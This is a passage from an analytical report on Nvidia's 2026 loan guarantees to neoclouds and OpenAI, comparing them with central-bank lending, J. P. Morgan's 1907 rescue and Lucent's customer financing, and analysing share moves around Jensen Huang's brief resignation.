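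Nvidia has reasons to prefer a guarantee to a discount. It can offer a guarantee to a neocloud without cutting prices for Amazon, which can already borrow cheaply. A discount would also reduce Nvidia's revenue and margin immediately, whereas most of the cost of a guarantee arises only if customers fail. Nvidia reported that the fair value of its $3.5 billion of neocloud lease guarantees was not significant. Nvidia also usually gets something in return for a guarantee, such as a share of the rent or a site that uses only its chips, so the true discount is smaller than 3%.

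### When demand falls

The lender in the example would lose 50% in a default only if it could sell the chips for about half of what the neocloud owed. If the chips sold for less, the lender would bear all the extra loss, because Nvidia's share is capped at $2.5 billion.

| Share of the loan lost in a default | Total loss | Nvidia pays | Lender loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
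| 50% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 80% | $8 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.5 billion |

A small fall in chip prices costs the lender nothing, but in a crash it bears most of the loss.

Defaults are also likely to happen together. Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed 20 of these loans, and on average one borrower defaults each year and costs Nvidia $2.5 billion. If the defaults are independent, five or more in the same year should happen only about once in 400 years. But all 20 neoclouds rent out the same kind of chip to the same kind of customer. In the extreme case, they all survive for 19 years and all fail in the twentieth. Nvidia's average cost is still $2.5 billion a year, but it has to pay the full $50 billion in one year.

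In Tully's scenario for such a year, AI companies earn too little to keep renting, data centres stand partly empty, and neoclouds stop paying interest. Lenders then seize the GPUs and sell them, so cheap used chips compete with Nvidia's new ones. If the loss on each of the 20 loans rose from 50% to 80%, the lenders would lose $110 billion in total instead of $50 billion. Nvidia would owe its $50 billion while its sales were falling.

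Nvidia might not be able to sell its shareholdings to pay that bill. In July, agreements with the companies or other investors temporarily barred it from selling at least $36.9 billion of its $47.7 billion in listed shares. It would also still have commitments to its suppliers, which included $87 billion for its 2028 financial year and $88 billion for the next even before the total rose to $390 billion.

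Nvidia's guarantees carry what bankers call wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is most likely to be in trouble when the lender needs it to pay. A lender could reasonably value Nvidia's guarantee highly as protection against the failure of one badly run neocloud, but much less as protection against a collapse in AI demand. When Meta backs a CoreWeave loan, it can pay out of its advertising income, so its promise depends less on the AI market than Nvidia's does.

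### Circular financing or wider access

Critics think Nvidia is using its own money to inflate demand. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities, who had the only "sell" rating on Nvidia's shares in November 2025, told Tully that "Nvidia is buying demand here." Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management was more worried about the customers' debts. She said the companies Nvidia funds were getting weaker and that Nvidia's support let them borrow more.

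The amount of money that Nvidia invests in companies and gets back as orders is fairly limited. In the half-year to July 2026, Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If every dollar invested had come back as an order, that money would have made up 24% of revenue. The real figure is probably a good deal lower, since companies also spend investors' money on salaries, buildings and power, and some don't buy chips at all.

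But this calculation leaves out the money that Nvidia's support attracts from others. In the original OpenAI plan, $10 billion from Nvidia would have led to $30 billion of chip sales, so at least two-thirds of the money for the chips would have come from outside lenders and investors. A guarantee can lead to sales without Nvidia spending anything at first. How much Nvidia's support adds to sales depends on whether those outsiders would have paid for the chips anyway.

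According to SemiAnalysis, many would not have. Nishball and colleagues argue that small buyers want GPUs and can pay for them, but have no credit rating to show lenders. Nvidia told its investors much the same about neoclouds and AI labs. The rental market in mid-2026 gives this some support. Start-ups that run AI models for customers wanted contracts of a year or less, but most neoclouds preferred five-year contracts because lenders wanted them. The few that still offered one-year contracts sometimes demanded the whole rent in advance. Customers don't usually accept such terms when demand is artificial. A neocloud with a guaranteed minimum income can accept shorter contracts, and Network World's *Nvidia's next move?* (2026) predicts that this will help smaller cloud companies compete.

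Nvidia also has a selfish reason to widen access, since neoclouds make it less dependent on the cloud companies that design their own chips. SemiAnalysis lists this among the programme's aims. The programme can still help the start-ups that get computing power, but this motive might lead Nvidia to support a neocloud whose prospects wouldn't satisfy an ordinary lender.

The defence fits the neocloud programme much better than it fits Ohio. By late August, Nvidia had pledged $144.5 billion in neocloud commitments and guarantees, of which $105 billion, or 73%, was for OpenAI. That looks more like securing a very big customer than opening the market to small ones.

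While chips are scarce, Nvidia's financial support mostly changes who gets them. But if the unsold servers reported later in the year signal a lasting glut, a guarantee could produce a sale that would not otherwise happen. That would strengthen the critics' argument, because Nvidia would be taking on risk to sell chips that had too few other buyers.

Rental prices are the best way to tell which account is right. Tully notes that Nvidia's customers were using their equipment, whereas the telecoms companies that borrowed from Nortel and Lucent around 2000 left much of theirs idle. If neoclouds keep renting GPUs to independent customers well above the guaranteed price, the demand is real and Nvidia earns money from its guarantee. If rents fall to the guaranteed price and Nvidia has to rent the GPUs itself, it will be paying to use chips it has already counted as sold. In SemiAnalysis's mid-2026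 example, GPUs rented for $6.75 an hour, well above the guaranteed $3.68, but rents had begun to fall by late in the year.

### Can Nvidia afford it?

The table adds up what Nvidia had at stake by late August 2026, apart from unpaid bills and its commitments to suppliers.

| Support | Most Nvidia could lose or have to pay |
|---|---|
| Shares it already owned | $99 billion |
| Promised share purchases | $25 billion |
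| Promises to rent neoclouds' capacity | $36 billion |
| Leases it expects to pass on | $20 billion |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio leases | $105 billion |
| Guarantees for neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$288.5 billion** |

Without the shares, the promises came to $189.5 billion, more than three times the $56.6 billion Nvidia had in cash and debt securities. With the shares, the total was $288.5 billion, which also exceeded Nvidia's shareholders' equity (its assets minus its liabilities) of $229 billion.

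Nvidia's profits make the promises look more affordable. It earned $120.1 billion in the year to January 2026. In November, it reported earning another $183.3 billion in the following nine months, including $65.3 billion in the October quarter. The promises equal about nine months of profit at that rate, and most would fall due over many years, if at all. Nvidia would also get something in return for much of the money, such as shares, computing power or the right to use a building.

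Nvidia could probably absorb the failure of several neoclouds, or even of OpenAI, as long as its chips were still selling well. A general slump would cause trouble, and the $390 billion of supply commitments would probably strain its finances sooner than the guarantees would. Nvidia's current profits are also a poor guide to what it could pay in a crisis, because profits would fall too.

Nvidia's largest cushion may be the money it gives to shareholders. It spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks in the October quarter, and its board had approved another $227.3 billion of buybacks. Nvidia could quickly stop the buybacks and use the cash to honour its guarantees, but it is under no obligation to stop them, and it can't recover money it has already paid out. Unlike a bank, which regulators require to hold capital against its guarantees, Nvidia can decide for itself how much to keep.

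Outsiders can't calculate the likely cost of Nvidia's promises from its accounts. The August report gives maximum amounts but doesn't estimate how likely customers are to default. It doesn't name the neoclouds in the guarantee programme or give their guaranteed prices. It also doesn't show how much revenue comes from companies that Nvidia has invested in or supported, the figure that would do most to settle the argument about circular financing. Its closest disclosure is an estimate that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, but Nvidia doesn't name the company or give the amount.

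The published version of the Ohio contract has similar gaps. Nvidia removed the formula for the covered loss and the credit rating at which the guarantee would end, saying that such details were confidential and "not material". Investors can see that Nvidia would owe at most $105 billion, but they can't work out how much it would owe if OpenAI defaulted.

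## Historical comparisons: central banks, private rescuers and sellers that lent to their customers

Nvidia's accounts show the most it could lose, but they can't show how a lender fares when many of its customers run out of money at once. Central banks have often faced that situation, as did the banker J. P. Morgan in 1907 and the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel around 2001.

### Bagehot's rule

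The standard advice for lending in a panic comes from *Lombard Street*, the English journalist Walter Bagehot's 1873 book on London's money market. Economists usually shorten the advice to "lend freely, against good collateral, at a high rate".

- **Freely**, because refusing one borrower who has good security frightens everyone else. Bagehot thought the news would spread through the market within half an hour.
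- **Against good collateral**, meaning whatever lenders accept in ordinary times, since even sound assets may find no buyer in a panic. Borrowers without it can fail. Bagehot thought they were a small minority.
- **At a high rate**, so that people who only want to borrow as a precaution stay away and the reserve lasts longer.

The Bank of England of Bagehot's day was more like Nvidia than a modern central bank is. It belonged to private shareholders, and an act of 1844 limited the banknotes it could issue. When the finance house Overend, Gurney failed in 1866, the Bank had about £5.8 million in reserve. It lent £13 million within days, its reserve ran out, and the government had to help by suspending the 1844 act, as it had in 1847 and 1857. The Bank could lend boldly because people expected the government to lift the limit. A government might also help Nvidia, but there is no comparable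 record to rely on.

Bagehot described an existing practice. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini, in *Bagehot for beginners*, found that the Bank of England gradually adopted it after 1847, and that the Bank's exposure to defaults fell as its emergency lending grew. Nvidia's exposure, by contrast, has risen as it has given more support.

Nvidia's guarantees don't fit Bagehot's rule well. They are capped, and the collateral behind many of the loans is Nvidia's own chips, which would lose value in the same slump. Criticising Nvidia for making loans cheaper would be unfair, because Bagehot's high rate was meant for a panic and Nvidia has so far lent in a boom. Uncertainty about what Nvidia would support is a bigger problem. Bagehot complained that nobody knew which securities the Bank of England would accept in a crisis, and Huang's promise to decide case by case leaves lenders with a similar doubt.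 According to the economist Thomas Humphrey, a credible promise to lend should ideally stop a panic before anyone borrows.

### The Federal Reserve in 2008 and 2020

The Federal Reserve cannot run out of money in this way. The Congressional Research Service's report to Congress, *Federal Reserve*, describes the Fed's ability to fund its emergency programmes as "virtually unlimited". These programmes operate under a law that lets the Fed lend to borrowers other than ordinary banks in unusual circumstances. They had $710 billion outstanding in November 2008.

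The Fed also used its normal powers. According to Weinberg's *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown*, the loans it auctioned to banks peaked at $493 billion, and the dollars it supplied to foreign central banks peaked at $586 billion. Banks had normally paid one percentage point more than the Fed's target rate for overnight loans, but in August 2007 the Fed halved that margin, contrary to Bagehot's advice on price.

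The Fed's crisis lending peaked at $793 billion in April 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Size of Federal Reserve COVID-19* (2021). The emergency programmes accounted for about $197 billion on 15 April, which more than halved within a week as markets recovered. Repos, in effect short-term loans against securities, fell from $496 billion in mid-March to zero by July.

The Fed acted against the cycle by lending when private lenders pulled back and letting its loans wind down when they returned. It made more than $30 billion in profit on its 2008 emergency loans and lost nothing on them. The lending may still have encouraged firms to take bigger risks by leading them to expect a rescue.

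Congress also disliked the Fed's rescues of individual firms, such as the insurer AIG. In a 2010 law, it tried to restrict emergency lending to broad programmes and required the Fed to publish borrowers' names after a delay. Nvidia picks individual customers and has not named the neoclouds in its guarantee programme.

The Fed has unlimited money and can help a firm that is short of cash, but it is not designed to help one whose debts exceed its assets. Congress created a separate fund for that problem in 2008. If an AI lab's income never covers the rent on its data centres, the lab is not merely short of cash, and a real central bank wouldn't be supposed to save it either.

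### J. P. Morgan in 1907

The United States had no central bank in 1907. The Treasury could deposit government money only in national banks, as ABA Banking Journal (2018) explains, but the worst trouble was at trust companies. Trust companies took deposits much as banks did but held cash equal to only about 5% of deposits, compared with 25% at national banks, according to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*.

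In October two speculators lost heavily on a copper company's shares, and depositors withdrew their money from the banks connected with the speculators. The New York Clearing House, an association through which the city's banks settled payments, calmed the depositors by examining those banks, declaring them solvent, forcing out their managers and offering them loans.

The Clearing House refused to lend to Knickerbocker Trust, one of the largest trust companies, because it was not a member. Morgan asked a younger banker, Benjamin Strong, to inspect Knickerbocker's books. Strong couldn't establish in the time available whether the company was solvent, and Morgan refused to help. Knickerbocker stopped paying depositors on 22 October, after they had withdrawn nearly $8 million. *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, calls this the panic's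 "Lehman moment".

The annual interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers jumped from 9.5% to 70% that day and reached 100% two days later. Morgan changed his mind and joined the Clearing House banks in supporting the next trust company in trouble. He also collected cash from banks and industrial firms to keep the stock exchange open, nearly $35 million according to the personal-finance site Money Crashers. American Heritage quotes a description of Morgan as a "one-man Federal Reserve Bank".

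But Morgan couldn't create cash; he could only persuade people who had it to lend it. For another two weeks, depositors kept withdrawing money from the trust company he had helped, and New York's trust companies lost more than 36% of their deposits between August and December. Moen and Tallman attribute much of the recovery to gold from abroad, which increased the country's cash supply. Industrial output still fell by 17% in 1908.

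Morgan also had interests of his own. U.S. Steel, a company he had helped create, paid $30 million for shares in Tennessee Coal and Iron, which saved a large brokerage that was close to failing. According to Citizendium's *Panic of 1907*, President Theodore Roosevelt had first promised U.S. Steel legal immunity, which it wanted because it already dominated the steel industry. A sole rescuer can largely set its own terms. Nvidia guaranteed OpenAI's rent when there was no panic, and in return it got a campus that will use almost only Nvidia's systems.

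Techstrong.it compares Huang with Morgan and suggests that the AI industry would look to Huang in a crisis. Huang's plan to raise $500 billion from outside investors resembles Morgan's method, but in an AI slump many of those investors would already hold loans backed by Nvidia's chips and might not want more. Morgan could turn to industrial firms that didn't depend on the trust companies for their income. Morgan was also 70 years old, and his authority came from his reputation, which he couldn't pass on to a successor.

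Earlier panics had not led to a central bank. Moen and Tallman (1999) argue that the panic of 1907 was different because it centred on trust companies, which the Clearing House did not control. The Clearing House's members learned that their private arrangements left out a large part of the financial system, and more of them saw the value of a central bank. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. An AI slump could likewise begin with a company that Nvidia doesn't support, perhaps a lab that runs on Google's chips, and Nvidia would have little reason to save it.

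### Lucent and Nortel

Lucent and Nortel sold equipment that carries telephone calls and internet traffic. In the late 1990s, many of their customers wanted long-term loans as a condition of placing orders. Lucent's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001), lists $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees that the company had made or promised by September 2000.

| Lucent, years to September | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
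|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees, made or promised | $8.1 billion | $5.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Part that customers had drawn | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Charge for bad debts and customer loans | $0.5 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Revenue | about $29 billion | $21.3 billion | $12.3 billion |

Falling demand turned the loans into losses in several steps.

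1. **The sellers planned to pass the loans on.** Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2001 explains that during 1999 and 2000 the company regularly found banks and other lenders to take them over.
2. **Customers cut their orders.** Telecoms companies' revenue grew more slowly, investors became reluctant to fund them, and they spent less on equipment.
3. **Outside lenders stopped taking the loans.** They worried about the borrowers and increasingly about the sellers. After a credit downgrade in February 2001, Lucent could no longer sell loans to a trust that it had set up to buy them.
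4. **Borrowers went bankrupt.** Winstar, an American telecoms company, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and the Australian mobile company One.Tel collapsed in May. Three projects, including these two customers' networks, cost Lucent about $1.3 billion in provisions, the sums a company sets aside for losses it expects.
5. **The sellers lent less.** Nortel's unused loan promises fell from $4.1 billion to $1.6 billion in a year. Some customers had failed to meet the conditions or had cut their orders, but the effect was to take away money just as other sources dried up.

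Nortel's revenue fell from $27.95 billion to $17.51 billion in 2001, and it lost $27.3 billion, as The Register's *Nortel in black pit of despair* (2002) reported. Lucent lost $16.2 billion in its 2001 financial year and another $11.8 billion the next year, according to the Associated Press's *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002).

Bad loans caused only a modest part of these losses. Lucent's $2.2 billion charge for bad loans in 2001 also covered ordinary unpaid bills, and it was equal to about a fifth of the $11.4 billion the company charged for cutting jobs, closing sites and abandoning products. Lucent blamed the fall in sales mainly on lower spending by large, established telecoms companies, and less on customers' credit problems. The popular story that lending to customers ruined Lucent is too simple, because the fall in orders did more damage. The loans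 probably made sales look healthier during the boom, and they added to the losses afterwards.

An article on the investment platform Webull roughly estimates that equipment makers lost between a third and 80% of what they had lent. It also compares that lending with Nvidia's $500 billion plan, but this comparison overstates the similarity because outside investors are supposed to provide nearly all of the plan's money.

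### How different is Nvidia?

Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was. Lucent's $8.1 billion of commitments equalled more than five years of profit at its 2000 rate. Nvidia's $144.5 billion of neocloud commitments and guarantees as of August 2026 equalled less than seven months of profit at its October rate. Relative to sales, though, the two companies' commitments were similar, at about 28% of a year's revenue for Lucent and 31% for Nvidia.

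Nvidia also collects its profits in cash. Its operations bring in around $200 billion a year, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* (2026). Lucent's operations used up $1.6 billion in cash in 1999 and $0.7 billion in 2000, while it was still reporting profits, partly because customers were slow to pay.

But high profits can disappear quickly. Lucent's gross margin fell from 40.5% to 9.7% in a year because it had to cover fixed costs with fewer sales and held stock it could no longer sell. Nvidia has no factories to pay for, but its supply commitments could reduce its margin in a similar way. *The Machine Must Be Fed* (Anderson, 2026) reports that these commitments rose from about $29 billion in October 2024 to $390 billion two years later. It also notes that Nvidia can change or cancel some of the agreements before it places firm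 orders, possibly at a cost. Lucent took a $508 million charge in 2001 to settle purchase commitments with its suppliers.

Nvidia's customers look stronger too, because more than half of its data-centre sales go to hyperscalers. This protects Nvidia against unpaid bills, but customers with plenty of money can still decide they have bought enough and order less. In 2001 Lucent's five largest customers accounted for about 40% of the fall in its sales of equipment for wired networks.

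Some of Nvidia's chips may sit idle for a time, as much telecoms equipment did. Anderson relays a Business Insider report that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia racks before it could install them, and then $3 billion more each month. Some of its sites had space but not enough electricity. A shortage of power is less worrying than a shortage of customers, but racks earn no rental income until they are installed.

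Anderson worked at the network equipment maker Cisco during the dot-com crash and remembers the company competing with its own unused routers on eBay. He cites one that cost an estimated $22,000 new and sold at auction, still in its crate, for $2,650, or 12% of the price. If a guarantee covered 25% of the value of a lender's GPUs and they resold for 12% of that value, the lender would lose the remaining 63%. One auction is weak evidence about routers in general, let alone GPUs, but it shows how far the price of working equipment can fall.

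Nvidia most resembles Lucent in the timing of its support. It greatly increased its investments in other companies in 2026, when money was plentiful. If it pulled back, AI developers and even hyperscalers might have to delay or reduce their spending, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*. Lucent's commitments shrank by 84% in two years as its customers' troubles grew, while the Fed's lending increased in both crises.

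### The comparison by function

| Function | Central bank | Nvidia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the resource | Creates reserves by crediting a bank's account | Needs wafers, memory and packaging to make chips, and cannot create money | Unlike |
| Setting its price | Sets the short-term interest rate that other rates tend to follow | Sets the price of its own chips, but rivals sell alternatives and it affects loan rates mainly for customers it backs | Partly alike |
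| Lending in a panic | Can make new loans to any sound borrower that the law allows | Would owe money on existing guarantees, up to a cap, but has no duty to offer new ones | Partly alike |
| Acting against the cycle | Lends more when private lenders withdraw | Has increased its support in a boom and would earn less in a slump | Unlike |
| Public mandate | Has legal duties, such as keeping prices stable | Has duties mainly to its shareholders | Unlike |
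| Independence | Sets interest rates without ministers' approval, though lawmakers can change its powers | Chooses its own deals, but answers to shareholders and needs government permission for some exports | Partly alike |
| What becomes of the profits | Pays them to the government after costs | Reinvests them or pays them to shareholders, who received about $26.0 billion in the July 2026 quarter, as NVIDIA reported | Unlike |

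### Doing the job without the title

A defender of the nickname could argue that the table gives too much weight to legal form. Private institutions did some of a central bank's work before 1913, and the New York Clearing House is the best example.

On 26 October 1907 the Clearing House arranged to issue loan certificates. A member bank that owed another member $1 million but wanted to keep its cash for depositors could pledge securities to the Clearing House, receive $1 million of certificates and pay with those. The other bank accepted them because it could use them to pay fellow members. The first bank therefore kept $1 million of cash for its depositors without anyone having to supply more. The Clearing House also did some of a supervisor's work by inspecting its members and removing bad managers.

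This is a good argument, and it means that Nvidia's lack of a public mandate doesn't by itself rule out the comparison to a central bank. Nvidia's guarantees resemble the certificates in that a landlord who doubts OpenAI's credit can rely on Nvidia's, much as a bank that doubted another member could rely on the Clearing House.

An association that included most of the city's important banks backed the certificates, and it could issue more of them as the panic grew. A guarantee from Nvidia depends on one company, which would have less money in an AI slump. Nvidia also can't issue anything that settles other people's debts, because a neocloud can't repay its bank in GPU-hours. A closer equivalent to the certificates would be a pool in which hyperscalers, chipmakers and lenders agreed in advance to support any sound company, including those that use chips from Nvidia's rivals.

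Even the Clearing House was not enough, because it had already turned Knickerbocker away, and its banks restricted cash withdrawals on the same day it arranged the certificates. A private institution can do part of a central bank's job, but the bankers with the most experience of doing so were among those who came to think a public one was needed.

### What three comparisons can show

Historical cases can show that something is possible and how it happens. Morgan's rescue shows that a private financier with limited money can keep a market open for a while. Lucent's accounts show that a seller's loans to its customers can go bad at the same time as its sales collapse.

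The failures of Lucent and Nortel can't show how likely Nvidia is to end up the same way. People remember those two companies because they failed so spectacularly. Cisco had promised customers $2.4 billion of loans, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and it survived. If half of all sellers that lend heavily to their customers got into serious trouble, two picked at random would both be in trouble a quarter of the time, so two failures are weak evidence that the risk is much higher than 50%. Lucent and Nortel also failed in the same telecoms crash, so they are closer to one case than two.

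The Lucent case is more useful as a guide to the order of events. Lucent lost the ability to sell loans to its trust in February 2001, two months before Winstar went bankrupt. If events followed the same order at Nvidia, outside investors would stop buying debt backed by its chips before its largest borrowers failed.

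## Market reactions: the eleven days without Jensen Huang

Lenders charge Nvidia's customers less when they trust Nvidia to support those customers, so sudden doubt about that support should hurt the companies that rely on it more than it hurts others. Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 raised that doubt, and his return on 23 November eased it. On the first morning, shares in Nvidia-backed neoclouds fell sharply while two of Nvidia's chip rivals rose, which is some evidence that the neoclouds depend on Nvidia's support. The larger moves that followed are weaker evidence because other bad news came out during the same period.

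### From resignation to return

According to Reuters' *‘Business as usual’* (2026), Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom American intelligence agencies were investigating over her ties to the Chinese government. That she was a spy is only alleged. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive.

On 17 November, hours before Nvidia's earnings call, Huang said he would be "honored" to return. The board ruled out his return the same day (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026, *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call*), but took him back six days later.

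The share moves reported for 12 November depend heavily on the hour. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down* reported CoreWeave down 13.6% before the market opened. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026) put the fall at 6.4% about half an hour after the opening, and *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026) put it at about 9% later in the day. Nvidia was down more than 7% that morning, according to *Nvidia Stock Plunges Over 7% as CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (Manfredi, 2026).

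Nvidia's worst day was 20 November, when its shares closed 14% lower at $125.53 (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). The Nasdaq share index fell 5.3% (Radar Digital, 2026, *Nasdaq falls 5.3% and Nvidia plunges 14% after news about SEC*). The table's figures for the early morning of 12 November are from The Jerusalem Post.

| When | Share or index | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | CoreWeave, after its earnings | up 25% to 27% |
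| 12 November, before the opening | Nvidia | down 10.3% |
| | CoreWeave | down 13.6% |
| | Nebius, which also gave a weak forecast | down 20% |
| | Micron (memory) | down 5.8% |
| | Dell (servers) | down about 7% |
| | AMD | up 2% |
| | Broadcom | up 1.4% |
| 12 November, later | CoreWeave | down about 9% |
| | Nebius | down 16% |
| 17 November, after the close | Nvidia | up more than 4% |
| 20 November, at the close | Nvidia | down 14.0% |
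| | Nasdaq | down 5.3% |
| 23 November, at the opening | Nvidia | up about 30% |

A 30% rise from $125.53 put Nvidia's share price at about $163 at the opening on 23 November. This was roughly its closing price on 13 November, before a week in which the stock lost 23%, or about $900 billion of market value (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*). The price had been about $182 just before the resignation, so investors had reversed the losses of the second week but not those of the first two days.

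### Why lenders might care who runs Nvidia

Joe Kaiser, who runs the investment firm Switchyard Partners, explained the worry to Gioino on the day Huang resigned. He said a firm such as Blackstone is willing to finance a CoreWeave project because it knows the project has "a written backstop" from Nvidia. If lenders decided that the guarantee was worth less than it had been a week before, the neoclouds would be in danger.

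CoreWeave had $35 billion of debt at the end of June. An extra percentage point of interest on all of it would cost $350 million a year, although fixed-rate loans would cost more only when CoreWeave refinanced them.

Kaiser's word "written" matters because a contract doesn't lapse when a chief executive leaves. Kress would have had to honour the guarantees Nvidia had already signed. Those could lose value only if Nvidia became less able to pay, and one resignation did little to its finances. But Kress could refuse to sign more, and Nvidia's support for the $500 billion financing plan and the expansion of the Ohio campus was still optional. If investors were worried about the financing policy, they had more reason to worry about these future deals than about the existing ones.

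Jun Bei Liu, a portfolio manager at Ten Cap, made a broader version of the argument in The Jerusalem Post's report. She said of the new data-centre businesses that depend on circular financing, "it's pretty much all by Nvidia". That is an exaggeration, since Meta has backed a CoreWeave loan, but it shows what some investors were thinking that morning.

The gains for AMD and Broadcom suggest that at least part of the first day's fall concerned Nvidia and the firms around it. If investors had simply lost faith in AI, shares in these two companies should have fallen too. The Jerusalem Post reported that investors expected the turmoil to create an opening for Nvidia's rivals.

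Shares in Micron and Dell fell even though neither company needs an Nvidia guarantee to borrow. Investors may have expected Nvidia to finance fewer data centres, which would reduce demand for memory and servers. They may also have thought that Nvidia would be worse at designing and selling chips without Huang. Either belief could have lowered both share prices, so the falls aren't evidence for one over the other.

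Hyperscalers would make a better comparison, because they use Nvidia's chips but can pay for them without its help. If Amazon and Microsoft had held steady while CoreWeave fell, that would point to financing as the cause. The Jerusalem Post's list of movers doesn't include them.

Interest rates on new Nvidia-backed loans would be the most direct test of whether lenders still trusted Nvidia's guarantee. If they had stopped trusting it, those rates should have risen towards the 10% or so that CoreWeave pays on its ordinary bonds. Reports from those days focused on share prices, which also depend on what is left for the owners after lenders are paid, so a 9% fall in CoreWeave's shares doesn't show that lenders charged it more interest.

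### What Kress told investors

On the 17 November call, Kress promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", Reuters reported. When an analyst asked what might change under new leadership, she said "it's business as usual". Hinchliffe (2026) quotes another reassurance from her, "We've got this", in *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

The first of these remarks could please shareholders, who may well want Nvidia to risk less money on its customers. It could also worry borrowers, since a neocloud that was hoping for a guarantee could expect harder questions. Kress also sounded less certain than Huang about Nvidia's investments in AI companies.

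Still, Kress had explained and defended the neocloud guarantees to analysts in August, and Nvidia kept her on as finance chief while she ran the company. None of her reported remarks suggested that she would try to escape a promise Nvidia had signed. Investors had some reason to expect her to make fewer new promises, but very little reason to think she would break existing ones.

Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% after the results, although the board had just refused to have Huang back. This is evidence against the view that the company's value depended on him. Jake Behan of the investment firm Direxion concluded that "the AI story can be bigger than Jensen Huang". But Nvidia had also raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from roughly 70% to about 75%, and the good sales news could have hidden the effect of the refusal.

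The gain didn't last. Nvidia fell 23% over the week, including 14% on Friday, so it must have already fallen about 10% between the previous Friday and Thursday's close.

### Taking the market's move out of the numbers

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a share's move belongs to the company. They first measure how the share usually moves with the market, over perhaps the 120 trading days before the event. They then work out

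abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where β (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α (alpha) is its average daily gain or loss when the market doesn't move. α is usually close to zero over a single day. The abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the move that the market alone would predict.

On 20 November the Nasdaq fell 5.3% and Nvidia fell 14.0%. With a β of 1, the market would account for 5.3 points of Nvidia's fall and leave 8.7 unexplained, while with a β of 2 it would account for 10.6 points and leave 3.4. The estimate therefore depends heavily on β, and a β measured in a calm period may be wrong for a panic.

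Nvidia is also large enough to move the index it is measured against. Suppose it makes up a tenth of the Nasdaq. Its 14% fall then accounts for 1.4 of the 5.3 percentage points the index lost, and the other companies fell by about 4.3% on average. Measured against those companies, with a β of 1, Nvidia's abnormal return is −9.7%. But some of them fell because Nvidia did, so subtracting their losses removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

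The last step is to compare the abnormal return with ordinary noise. If the unexplained part of Nvidia's daily move has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a fall of 8.7 points is almost three standard deviations and unlikely to be chance. Even then, the method shows only that something happened to Nvidia that day. It works best when a single piece of news arrives without warning, which was far from the case in November 2026.

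- **AI shares were already falling.** Nvidia lost about $2.7 trillion of market value between its October peak and 20 November, as Ma reported. With about 24 billion shares, the fall from $182 to $125.53 explains some $1.4 trillion of this. Nearly half had therefore gone before Huang resigned. Investors were also worried that the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.
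- **Investors saw the resignation coming.** Nvidia lost about $450 billion in the days after Huang admitted the affair and before he left, according to Gioino. The Jerusalem Post puts the loss since the board announced its investigation at about $300 billion. A study that starts on 12 November misses all of this.
- **Neoclouds had news of their own.** Someone who held $100 of CoreWeave shares on 10 November had about $125 after the next day's rally and about $114 after the 9% fall. Part of the fall may have been investors taking their profits. Nebius told investors on 12 November that its revenue for 2026 would be at the low end of its forecast.
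- **News of an inquiry spread.** On 17 November, the day of the results, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia. On 20 November Reuters reported that the inquiry concerned possible accounting issues. This is the obvious explanation for much of that day's 14% fall.
- **At least one fund had to sell.** A fund that holds only companies led by their founders had more than 6% of its money in Nvidia and 90 days to get out, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia After Jensen Huang*. Such a fund sells whatever it thinks of Kress.

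The rise on 23 November also had more than one possible cause. Investors learned that Huang was returning, that the government did not regard him as a security risk and that, according to President Trump, it had no evidence that he had broken the law. They may have valued the end of a fight with Washington as much as his return, so the 30% does not measure the value they placed on his judgement.

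The first morning remains the best evidence, because it was most directly linked to the resignation and included companies on both sides of it. It suggests that some investors thought neoclouds were worth less without Huang at Nvidia, but it doesn't show how much less.

### How Huang came back

Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the Financial Times' account, which names Uber's founder Travis Kalanick, the Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood and the investors Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner, among others. One ally arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President JD Vance. Kress did not take part in the talks.

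Some of these people had business interests at stake as well as friendship. Goldman Sachs is one of the six firms in the $500 billion plan, and Baker invests in the industry and had publicly defended Nvidia's guarantees. Their involvement fits the view that Huang's financing policy was valuable to people outside Nvidia, though Underwood may have acted purely as a friend. Current and former employees and Elon Musk also signed a petition for Huang's return, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

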